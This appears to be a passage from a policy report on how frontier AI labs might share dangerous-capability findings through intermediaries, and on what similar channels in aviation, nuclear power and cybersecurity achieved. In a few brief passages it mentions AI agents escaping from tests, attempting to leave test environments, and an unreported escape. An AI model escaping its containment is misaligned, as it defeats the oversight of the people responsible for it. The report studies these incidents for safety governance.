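SCRAM shows that companies will contribute sensitive figures if nobody else can read them. But *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, found that the published totals revealed sensitive information about individual companies, as in the simple example. Magrefty used linear programming, which can find the values consistent with a set of constraints. Each published total adds a constraint, so the range of possible values for each company can shrink as totals accumulate. He judged existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed new ones, including a version of randomised response and a way of grouping similar values before publishing them, both of which give up some accuracy for privacy.

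Pooled figures work for questions such as how many labs have seen a problem and how much it cost them, but not for warnings about a particular model, because those are useful only if someone learns which model it is.

### What the recipient loses

Each recipient in the invented case needs different details, so any detail a channel removes from a finding may be one that somebody needs. Without the date and model version, Lab B may spend a week trying to reproduce a problem it has already fixed. If the channel also removes both labs' names, the finding might read, "A widely available model may be able to assist attacks on infrastructure." That statement is safe to circulate but nearly impossible to check, and a lab that wanted to frighten people about its competitors could write it without having run any test.

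Lab A can avoid much of this loss by sending each recipient its own version and marking the fullest ones AMBER+STRICT. An intermediary that knows the names could also pass questions back to Lab A without revealing Lab A's identity. The Frontier Security Institute hopes to play this role.

Lab B's name is the hardest detail to decide on, because hiding it protects both the public and Lab B's reputation. Naming Lab B helps attackers while its model is still dangerous, but that reason for secrecy becomes much weaker once Lab B has repaired the model or has had a reasonable time to repair it. A time limit would therefore be sensible in any rule that hides which lab a finding is about. For example, Lab B's name might stay out of wider reports for 90 days, with an extension only if Lab B showed it needed longer to finish the repair.

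## Neutral intermediaries between labs and government

Somebody has to know Lab B's name to decide when to release it, and Lab A may not want that role to go to a rival or an agency with power over it. An intermediary is a separate body that takes findings from several labs and passes on a combined or anonymised version. The Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit in Washington, has proposed to do this for American labs. An earlier proposal would have given a similar job to a government office.

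### How a finding would travel

Suppose Lab A sends an intermediary its result about the water utility. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), the earlier proposal, has a sensible list of what the report should include. The report would identify the developer and the model, describe every relevant test and its result, and state the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would omit the model's design, training data and training methods, which are commercially sensitive and attractive to thieves.

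Labs need to report every test to the intermediary, because a lab that ran twenty tests and reported only the five on which its model scored lowest would make the model look safe without lying. But collecting full reports also creates a risk, because a spy who breaks into the intermediary gets several labs' secrets at once.

Next the staff check the report. They can repeat Lab A's test on Lab B's public model, but they can't repeat a test on Lab A's unreleased model unless Lab A lets them. If they pass on a result they couldn't repeat, they lend their reputation to a claim they haven't verified, which may be worse than passing it on without their endorsement.

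The intermediary's staff should combine the labs' reports before removing names, though labs would probably like their names removed sooner. If the four labs whose models breached systems in tests by the contractor Irregular had each sent in a report with the names already removed, the intermediary might have told officials about four independent failures. Staff who could see the contractor's name would have had a good chance of spotting the shared problem.

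Combining labs' results is difficult even when the labs are named. Some experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues warned that one company's test often can't easily be run on another company's model. If Lab A's model completes eight of ten stages in one simulated attack and Lab B's completes eight of twenty in a different one, the average of 60 per cent is meaningless. The intermediary would do better to describe the two results separately or persuade the labs to run the same test.

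Even when an intermediary's staff remove the names from a report, they can leave in enough detail for a rival to guess the source, or cut so much that nobody can fix the problem.

Then the staff have to explain the finding to officials who don't work on AI. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a "high" danger rating, which one reader might take to mean about 10 expected deaths and another 1,000 or more. They recommend borrowing a system from cybersecurity that sorts problems by what the reader should do, with labels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". The staff can also leave out the conditions of a test. Lab A's testers attacked a simulated network, but an official who hears only that a public model "can attack water systems" may think somebody has already attacked a real one.

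Finally, officials will have questions, perhaps about whether the attack works on a particular make of pump controller. The intermediary would put these to Lab A without naming it to the officials. A question can be sensitive, since the lab can learn from it what the government is worried about. Relaying questions also takes time. The UK AI Security Institute has a shorter route because it talks to the developers directly. Xander Davies, who leads its attack team, says companies try to fix the problems it finds and "report something back to us", according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

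### The Frontier Security Institute

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, announced the Institute on 2 June 2026. The Institute's executive director, Isaac "Ike" Harris, is a former naval officer who has also worked for the Secretary of Defense and a House committee on China. The most detailed account of its plans comes from a preview of its website that was online in May. On the preview's main page, *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, the Institute calls itself a clearinghouse between the labs and the federal government. It gives three reasons for needing one and claims that each would be enough on its own.

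The Institute's first reason is antitrust. It argues that labs can't share findings directly without legal risk, and elsewhere in the preview it says they "cannot legally" share them at all. The second claim goes too far, as the section on competition law explained.

The second reason, attribution, is more convincing. A lab that speaks publicly about a rival's model, or about a threat its own model has revealed, risks trouble. But a lab can already avoid this by speaking privately to CAISI. An intermediary helps only if the lab also wants to hide its name from the government, or if nobody would believe a warning from a single competitor.

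The third is capacity. The Institute says the government lacks the technical depth, contracting speed and forecasting ability to keep up. There is some evidence for this. CAISI will receive about $10 million this year, The Indian Express reports, while the British institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing. The sums aren't directly comparable, because the British one isn't an annual budget, but the gap is large. Still, a shortage of public capacity is also a reason to build more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" inside the Commerce Department, with its own high-security computers and specialist staff.

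The Institute also claims that nobody else is doing this work. That is fair for pooling labs' findings for federal officials without attribution, but less fair for bringing labs and government together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs and national security leaders, are working on how to secure advanced AI development.

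The pooling would happen in a programme called Lab Distillation, an awkward name because labs use "distillation" to mean training one model on another's outputs. The Institute describes the method as "whitewashing attribution", which is more awkward because whitewashing usually means hiding somebody's faults. Three other programmes would test models for the Pentagon, study how AI affects nuclear deterrence and teach policymakers about AI.

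The Institute's *For AI Researchers* offers labs independent evaluations, help putting technical results into operational language, and closed-door talks with national security officials, "with editorial standards on both sides". It doesn't explain what those standards are. A lab would want to know whether it may read a summary of the talks before anyone else does and whether it may delete sentences from it. Allowing deletions could let the lab remove embarrassing findings, but forbidding them might lead the lab not to mention those findings at all. A workable rule would let the lab correct mistakes and mark trade secrets but leave the conclusions to the Institute.

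The official announcement is more modest than the preview. In it, the Center for AI Safety calls the Institute a "translation layer" between AI developers and the people in national security who buy, govern and use their systems. The Center lists initial work on securing advanced models, how operators test and use them, and AI's effects on geopolitical stability, but not on pooling the labs' findings. A summary of Harris's interview on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* after the launch is also about how to evaluate models for military use. The Institute may have postponed or dropped the pooling, or its press office may have left it out.

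For now, the clearinghouse is best treated as a plan. The preview names no participating lab and contains no attribution rules. According to the Institute's *Research* page, its first publications were still in preparation. The Institute may have made progress since May, but no lab appears to have announced that it is sending findings there, and the Institute does not appear to have published a synthesis.

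### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues published their proposal in June 2024, after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and non-profits. They use "dual-use capability" to mean one that could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders. They modeled their proposal on the private reporting of software flaws.

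One approach to sharing dangerous-capability findings divides the work among three groups. Finders discover a capability. A coordinator receives their reports, sorts them and passes the important ones to defenders, who can do something about the danger. Defenders include government agencies, AI developers and companies in exposed industries.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Frontier Security Institute (preview) |
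|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, hired testers, independent researchers, whistleblowers and government testers | Frontier labs |
| Who coordinates | Preferably a government office | A private non-profit |
| Duty to report | Preferably set by Congress | None |
| Who receives the result | Whoever can defend against the danger | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions |
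| Names | The report names the developer, but the coordinator can hold back details such as who did the testing | The Institute removes them |

The last two rows matter most for the water utility. Under the 2024 proposal, Lab A's report would go from the coordinator to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which would lead a standing group on cyber threats. CISA would try to confirm the result and alert the National Security Council if it was serious enough. Agencies and the developer would then use the model to look for weak points in infrastructure and repair them. The Frontier Security Institute doesn't list utilities, or the agencies that look after them, among its main audiences, so a warning could reach the Pentagon but not the utility.

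Other groups would handle other dangers, with the health department leading on biological weapons, for example, and the nuclear security agency on nuclear ones. The coordinator could send a report to a whole group at once, and the group's members would already know whom to work with. No existing agency was an obvious choice to lead on models that act outside human control, so the coordinator would have to handle those itself. They would have included the agents that escaped from tests in 2026.

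O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them from five to ten companies. In September 2026, labs and researchers were working through tens of thousands of incidents. Even at the top of that range, the office would take 20 years to handle 20,000 reports. Most of those incidents probably wouldn't qualify as dual-use capabilities, but somebody would have to sort them, so the office would need a clear threshold for what to send.

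The proposal also improves on a voluntary clearinghouse by calling for ways to verify that reports are complete and accurate, penalties for labs that fail to report, and protections for whistleblowers. A tester who thinks a lab is withholding a dangerous result could then go directly to the coordinator, which would make it easier to distinguish that lab from one with nothing to report.

The proposal built partly on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required some developers to report test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress has not created the office.

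As a fallback, O'Brien and colleagues considered a coordinator outside government, like the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long coordinated reports of software flaws. Such a coordinator could start without a new law and might hire more easily, partly because its staff might not need security clearances. They still preferred a government office, mainly because the information affects national security and needs strong protection. They made the same objection to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, and added that a body covering every kind of AI risk could receive too many reports to spot an urgent one quickly.

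One newer idea is to use organisations that are already partly inside government. According to a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 has no criteria for the "trusted partners" who may receive advanced models early. The proposal is for NIST to publish some, and for federally funded research centres, such as those run by the non-profits MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, to assess the standards for evaluating frontier models. It doesn't cover pooling findings, but such centres would be natural candidates for that job because they work under long-term government contracts and are used to handling secrets.

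### How neutral the Institute would be

The Institute claims in *Built for the decisions that actually get made* that its work has "no commercial pressure, no political alignment, no contracting incentive".

The Institute's *The Team* says that the Center for AI Safety "funds our work", so the Institute has the advantage of not being funded directly by the labs, unlike the Frontier Model Forum. The Institute also says that it has its own leadership and editorial standards.

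The parent, however, is not neutral in the debate over AI. The Center for AI Safety describes its work as research and advocacy, and its *Newsroom* announces a head of public engagement whose job is to turn safety research into narratives that "reach and move audiences". That is legitimate, but an official who receives an alarming summary might wonder whether an advocate chose the findings. The Institute also has a view. Its *For National Security Leaders* says that adopting AI and strengthening America's strategic advantage support each other, and offers help with buying AI systems. A body that wants the Pentagon to use more AI has some reason to play down a finding that would stop a purchase. These two biases push in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

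The Institute's partnership with Scale AI is harder to reconcile with the claim about contracting incentives. Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers and to the military, and the two organisations are building a framework for judging how well a model suits a particular military use. A vendor gains if the Pentagon's tests require what it sells. Meta also bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI in 2025, so a lab whose findings the Institute might pool owns a large part of the Institute's partner. Nobody has shown that this has influenced the Institute, but other labs would still want a written assurance that Scale AI can't see their reports.

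The Institute's fellows are outside experts who typically keep their main jobs, which may be at AI labs or defence contractors, while they publish evaluations and give congressional testimony under the Institute's name. The Institute reviews whatever carries its brand, which can catch a biased paper but can't make a fellow from Lab B forget what he read in Lab A's reports. The simplest solution is to keep anyone with a job at a lab or a vendor away from the raw reports.

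The Institute's leaders have worked in the Navy, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, but the preview doesn't mention whether the staff hold security clearances or have a secure place to store classified material. If the staff lack these, officials couldn't explain their reasons for asking a particular question about Lab A's attack. But relying on clearances would make the Institute dependent on the government in a new way, because the government grants them and can take them away.

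The Institute also has no power to make a lab hand anything over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute doesn't either. Goodwill from the labs isn't always enough, since the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from frontier models for a time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The British institute had resumed testing by October 2026. A tester that can lose its access has a reason to be lenient with those who control that access, and a small non-profit has more to fear from losing it than a government does.

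Contracts could give an intermediary some of the power it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting agreements that the Department of Homeland Security already uses to share information. Under these agreements, the finder promises accurate and fully documented reports. The agencies promise to use the reports only for agreed purposes, to keep them from the finder's competitors and to say at once if they break a promise. An intermediary could add a right to inspect the original test logs. A lab could still refuse to sign, but the intermediary would learn something from the refusal.

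### Whether a go-between removes the antitrust risk

Competition law still applies when labs share findings through a third party. The Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions about two trade associations that circulated information from their members. In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), hardwood producers sent their association detailed reports on sales, stocks and production. The association circulated the reports to members with letters warning against overproduction, and the Court found the scheme illegal. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), the Court accepted an association that circulated average costs and figures on past sales, because there was no proof that members had used them to agree on prices or output.

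Removing company names from shared data doesn't settle whether the sharing is legal. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected figures from competing meat processors and sold them detailed reports. Chicken buyers had already alleged in their own lawsuits that processors could identify the companies behind the supposedly anonymous figures. In the casino case described earlier, the alleged intermediary was shared software.

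In guidance for health care issued in the 1990s, American agencies said they would normally not challenge a survey of competitors' prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, and it never covered AI, but its conditions show why labs would find such a standard hard to meet. Five labs of equal size would qualify, at 20 per cent each, but four would be too few. Three months is also far too long to delay a warning about a water system. However, a warning contains no prices, so labs have less need of this protection.

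The antitrust risk depends mostly on what the intermediary tells the labs. If it briefs only officials, no lab learns anything about its rivals, so the arrangement is unlikely to help them collude. The Frontier Security Institute's plan is fairly safe in this respect because it is aimed mainly at the federal government. The risk grows when an intermediary passes information back to the labs. Suppose three labs tell the intermediary that they intend to postpone their next models, the intermediary tells a fourth that most of the field is waiting, and the fourth then waits too. Even though the labs never spoke to each other, a plaintiff could argue that they reached an agreement through the intermediary.

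An intermediary changes the antitrust risk more than it removes it. Its trained staff can delete a release date before a rival sees it, a safeguard that is absent when two engineers talk at a conference. Its records could prove that the labs exchanged only technical facts, or they could give a plaintiff a full account of the exchanges in one set of files. The intermediary should refuse information about costs and release plans unless an official needs it, and it should never tell one lab how another intends to respond to a warning.

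### Who checks the intermediary

The more officials rely on an intermediary, the more it can shape what they believe. If an intermediary has fifty findings and an official has time for five, choosing those five influences the official even when every sentence is accurate. The Institute offers briefings, evaluations and congressional testimony, so it could reach both the people who write the rules and those who apply them. Its staff are unelected, and the Freedom of Information Act covers agencies, not private non-profits, so the public could request documents an agency received but not what the intermediary left out.

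Labs could also gain too much influence. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the Institute promises officials analysis that they won't mistake for advocacy, and it promises labs "validation that the labs can stand behind", but a lab won't always want to stand behind an honest result.

A fair reply to this objection is that labs already brief officials themselves, each with its own interests, and a body that hears from several labs may give a more balanced picture than any one company. Officials can also ignore the body's advice. But that freedom matters little if they have no other source, and the Institute justifies its own existence by arguing that the government can't keep up without help.

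Publishing the intermediary's rules is the easiest safeguard, since it reveals nothing about any finding. The rules should state who may read a raw report, who pays the intermediary, which outside jobs its staff may hold, and whether a lab can change a summary. Officials would then know how a finding reached them.

An access log records who opened which report and when. It could show that a fellow with a job at a lab had opened a rival's results. The log is useful only if someone outside the intermediary reads it, perhaps an auditor whom the labs and the government choose together.

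The intermediary could also publish yearly totals of the reports it received, confirmed and passed on. If it confirmed only 10 of 200 reports, officials should treat its briefings with more caution than if it confirmed 150. There are so few labs that a monthly count might identify one of them, which is a good reason to publish only once a year.

None of these measures would reveal whether the staff had toned down reports before passing them on. An auditor would need to compare some of the originals with the briefings to find out. Suppose the staff had softened 10 of the year's 200 reports. An auditor who picked 20 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them, and one who picked 40 would have about a nine-in-ten chance. The audit would cost little compared with running the intermediary, but the auditor would become one more person who knows the labs' secrets.

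## What similar channels achieved in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Other industries have run confidential safety channels for decades, and the Frontier Model Forum names aviation and nuclear energy in its brief as fields AI companies can learn from. The record across these industries shows that people will use a well-designed channel. There is much less evidence that the channels prevented accidents or attacks, because many other things changed at the same time.

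### Pilots' reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. They told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA slides (2021).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following May. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would put people off using the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

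According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report from a pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker within five working days. The analysts are experienced aviation staff and can phone the reporter if something is unclear. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and remove all other identifying details. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals. The FAA may not ask NASA who was involved, and NASA may not give the FAA that information.

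Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The case did not involve a crime, an aircraft accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

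The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total has passed two million. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't require recipients to act on them, but some do. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one.

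These repairs are good evidence that warnings reached people who could use them. NASA's briefing does not estimate how many accidents they prevented. The number of reports doesn't measure this either, since it can rise because flying has become more dangerous or because more pilots want immunity. It fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. An undated reference page, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid sample.

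Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it would be very hard to work out how much of the improvement came from the reports. The 1974 crash also led the FAA to require ground proximity warning systems, which alert pilots who are about to fly into terrain, and aircraft, radar and training improved as well.

### Flight data that rival airlines pool

Pilots can report only what they notice. In 2007 the FAA and several airlines began Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which adds the speed, height and many other measurements that airliners record throughout a flight. The airlines remove the pilots' identities and give the data to MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA. About 40 airlines now take part, and they operate nearly all American airline flights.

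MITRE can see every airline's data. Airlines can't see each other's, but each can compare its own record with a combined figure for the industry. If one airline's pilots keep getting terrain warnings on the way into an airport, and other airlines' pilots get them just as often, the cause is probably the route and not the airline's training. The FAA sees combined results and has agreed not to use the data to punish airlines or crews, except in cases such as crimes. A board of government and industry representatives decides what MITRE may study.

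ASIAS got nearly every competitor to contribute, but it is harder to show that pooling the data saved lives. A joint government and industry safety group reported that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, but most of that decline came before ASIAS had collected much data. Fatal airline accidents have since become so rare that a few years without one are only weak evidence that sharing data prevents them.

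Strict limits on access can also keep useful results from people who need them. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own safety inspectors had little access to ASIAS.

Even a warning that reaches the right agency may not lead to action. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Pilots had also described such encounters in voluntary reports. The Federal Aviation Administration had the data before the collision, but helicopters were still using the route where it happened.

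### The nuclear industry's private inspector

The nuclear industry also built its channel after a warning failed to reach operators who needed it. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor tried to get a warning sent to other plants. It never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar valve stuck open 18 months later and part of the reactor core melted.

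The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO circulates lessons from equipment failures and mistakes to every plant. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but gives them to the plant's chief executive and discusses performance at closed meetings with the heads of other nuclear companies.

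A poor rating is embarrassing at such a meeting, and it can also be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The companies have a strong reason to put pressure on each other, because they have known since Three Mile Island that one careless operator could turn the public and the government against all of them.

Peer pressure did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little response from its owner. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have carried far more weight once the regulator had acted.

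Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the country's nuclear plants produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000. Output measures reliability more than safety, but emergency shutdowns also became much rarer.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, some weak plants closed, and changes in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. There is also no group of American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. INPO's inspections did not prevent a serious failure at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

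The main criticism of INPO is that people who live near a plant can't find out how it is rated. The public interest group Critical Mass sued to get INPO's reports on safety problems, which INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC on condition that they stay confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. INPO's supporters argue that companies would be less frank if the public could read the reports. They may be right, but the secrecy also makes INPO's performance hard to check.

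### Automated sharing of cyber threats

Cybersecurity has two relevant kinds of channel. One is the sector information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which companies usually pay to join. A bank that discovers an attack, for example, can send the details to its sector's center. Staff there can remove the bank's name, compare the attack with other members' reports and circulate a warning under a Traffic Light Protocol label. Companies keep paying to belong, which suggests they find the warnings useful but doesn't show that they suffer fewer successful attacks.

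The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs the second channel, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). AIS opened in March 2016, after Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It is free and sends attackers' addresses and similar data between computers. Companies can connect directly or through an ISAC. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) has audited AIS several times, so its results are much better documented than those of most channels. The table uses figures from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

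| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The totals depend heavily on one or two contributors. Volume collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about nine million items left. The Record reports that the agency had "unspecified security concerns" about transferring its information to AIS. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the items available to all participants. CISA's counts for 2019 and 2020 may also be unreliable, since DHS OIG could not verify them (*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the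 Cybersecurity Act*, 2022).

Receiving a large volume of data did not always help participants. In DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), 11 of 17 participants complained that the indicators lacked the context they needed to choose a response. A company can't tell from an address alone what the attacker was doing or whether the threat is still current. Participants told the 2022 auditors about false alarms, some involving addresses known to be harmless.

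Opinions were more favorable in the 2025 audit, and the private companies interviewed called AIS useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave any feedback, and those who had stopped paying attention to AIS were probably the least likely to reply. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $9,500 for each participant in 2024.

None of these audits measured whether AIS reduced successful attacks. A simple comparison between participants and other companies would not show this either, because companies that join are likely to have better security staff already. Attackers also change their methods, so the number of attacks can rise even when a channel stops some of them.

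### Whether legal protection alone produced sharing

AIS is the best available test of the claim that organisations would share if the law protected them. The 2015 Act gave them the protections from lawsuits, disclosure and antitrust claims described earlier, but only 2 of the 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The other 243 could receive warnings without contributing any, the same free-rider problem as in the model of the labs' incentives. The protections were in force throughout the period in the table, so they can't explain why participation rose by about 60 per cent and then fell by about two-thirds.

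The audits point to more practical obstacles. Smaller organisations lacked the staff to convert their findings into the format that AIS required. Some federal agencies did not want their information to reach participants abroad. CISA had no dedicated staff for AIS in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 the AIS manager was spending only a fifth of her time on it. NASA, by contrast, has specialists who read each pilot's report and can phone the pilot to ask what happened.

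Other official reviews are more favourable to the law. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), from Congress's audit office, concluded that the Act had helped sharing, and that before the Act outside organisations had no readily available way to share threat information. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), by seven inspectors general, found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. It lists many channels besides AIS, including FBI briefings and a Treasury data feed for banks.

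As these reviews show, AIS is only part of what the Act protects. Because of the law, companies may have shared more with each other, or with agencies by email, and the AIS figures would not include this. But the reviews mainly cover whether agencies followed the Act and passed information on, not whether this stopped any attacks. AIS therefore shows that legal protection was not enough to get most participants to share, though the protection may still have been useful.

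The immunity for pilots is a stronger incentive than the Act because it covers the original mistake. A pilot who flew at the wrong height may avoid a suspension by filing a report. A company that shares an attacker's address is protected mainly from risks created by sharing, which it could also avoid by keeping quiet. In the earlier model, the Act can at best reduce *c*, the cost of disclosure, to zero, whereas the pilot's immunity can make it negative. Like the Act, the proposed antitrust exemption for AI labs would remove a deterrent to sharing but add little incentive to share.

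### How frontier AI compares

The table compares these channels with the exchange among frontier labs on five features that affect whether people share and whether sharing helps. The entries are judgements, and the frontier AI entry covers a wide range of findings.

| Feature | ASRS | ASIAS | INPO | AIS | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Anyone who works in aviation | About 40 airlines | Every US nuclear operator | Few of the participants | Six companies in the Forum |
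| Frequency of events | Hundreds of reports a day | Data from daily flights | Frequent faults, very rare disasters | Constant attacks | Many incidents, few new dangerous capabilities |
| Is the shared fact a competitive secret? | Seldom | Partly | Seldom | Seldom | Often for capabilities, less often for jailbreaks |
| Does an adversary gain from a leak? | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, especially from methods |
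| Is there a regulator behind it? | Yes, the FAA | Yes, the FAA | Yes, the NRC | Only in some sectors | Some reporting laws, but no US licensing body |

NASA can publish a pilot's account anonymously because thousands of pilots could have written it, whereas six labs are too few for a lab's report to stay anonymous. But NASA takes reports from individuals, and the labs have thousands of employees. A similar channel for lab staff could collect findings that a company would rather keep quiet, as long as the reports did not describe tests that only a few people had worked on.

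Aviation's methods suit frequent events. The labs had tens of thousands of incidents to examine in 2026, enough to look for patterns. An intermediary could, for instance, count how often agents try to leave a test environment and compare the counts across different kinds of test. But nobody should wait for a trend when a model can help design a biological weapon, so INPO's practice of warning every plant after a single serious event is a better example there.

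The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on competition. When INPO began, most American utilities had a local monopoly and lost no customers by helping another plant. Airlines compete, but few passengers choose one based on safety details such as how its pilots approach a particular runway. A lab's finding about a dangerous capability, however, may describe something the lab hopes to sell. Reports on jailbreaks and escaped agents are closer to what airlines and nuclear plants share, so they are a more promising place to start.

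The danger of leaks makes AI more like cybersecurity than aviation. NASA can put a report of a confusing chart in a public database because publicity helps pilots and gives an attacker little. A working jailbreak has to be shared with fewer people, which leaves fewer who can check the finding or act on it. A channel can also lose a lot when a major contributor stops trusting it, as AIS did when a federal agency left over security concerns.

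The aviation and nuclear channels also operate alongside regulators with enforcement powers. Airlines must report accidents, and nuclear plants must report serious events, regardless of what they share voluntarily. This supports the Forum's advice to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, but doesn't support relying on voluntary sharing alone. Pilots value immunity because the FAA could otherwise punish them, and Peach Bottom's operator had reason to act on INPO's complaints because the NRC could close the plant.

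Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, reached a similar view after studying seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect government-enforced standards to make AI labs the most secure and to burden them the most. They rate an industry-run certification scheme medium-low on both security and likely compliance, because the incentive to join would be weak. These ratings are forecasts about protecting labs from theft and misuse rather than sharing findings, but INPO's history fits them. INPO's members were under pressure from an insurer and a regulator, and AI labs have no close equivalent of either.

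If an American regulator gained the power to fine labs, it could offer them the same terms that pilots get. A lab that reported an accidental escape within 10 days would avoid the fine but still have to repair the damage. A lab that acted deliberately or hid the incident would get no protection. OpenAI waited at least 29 days in the Medicare case, so it would have missed the deadline, but the chance to avoid a fine would have given it a good reason to report sooner.
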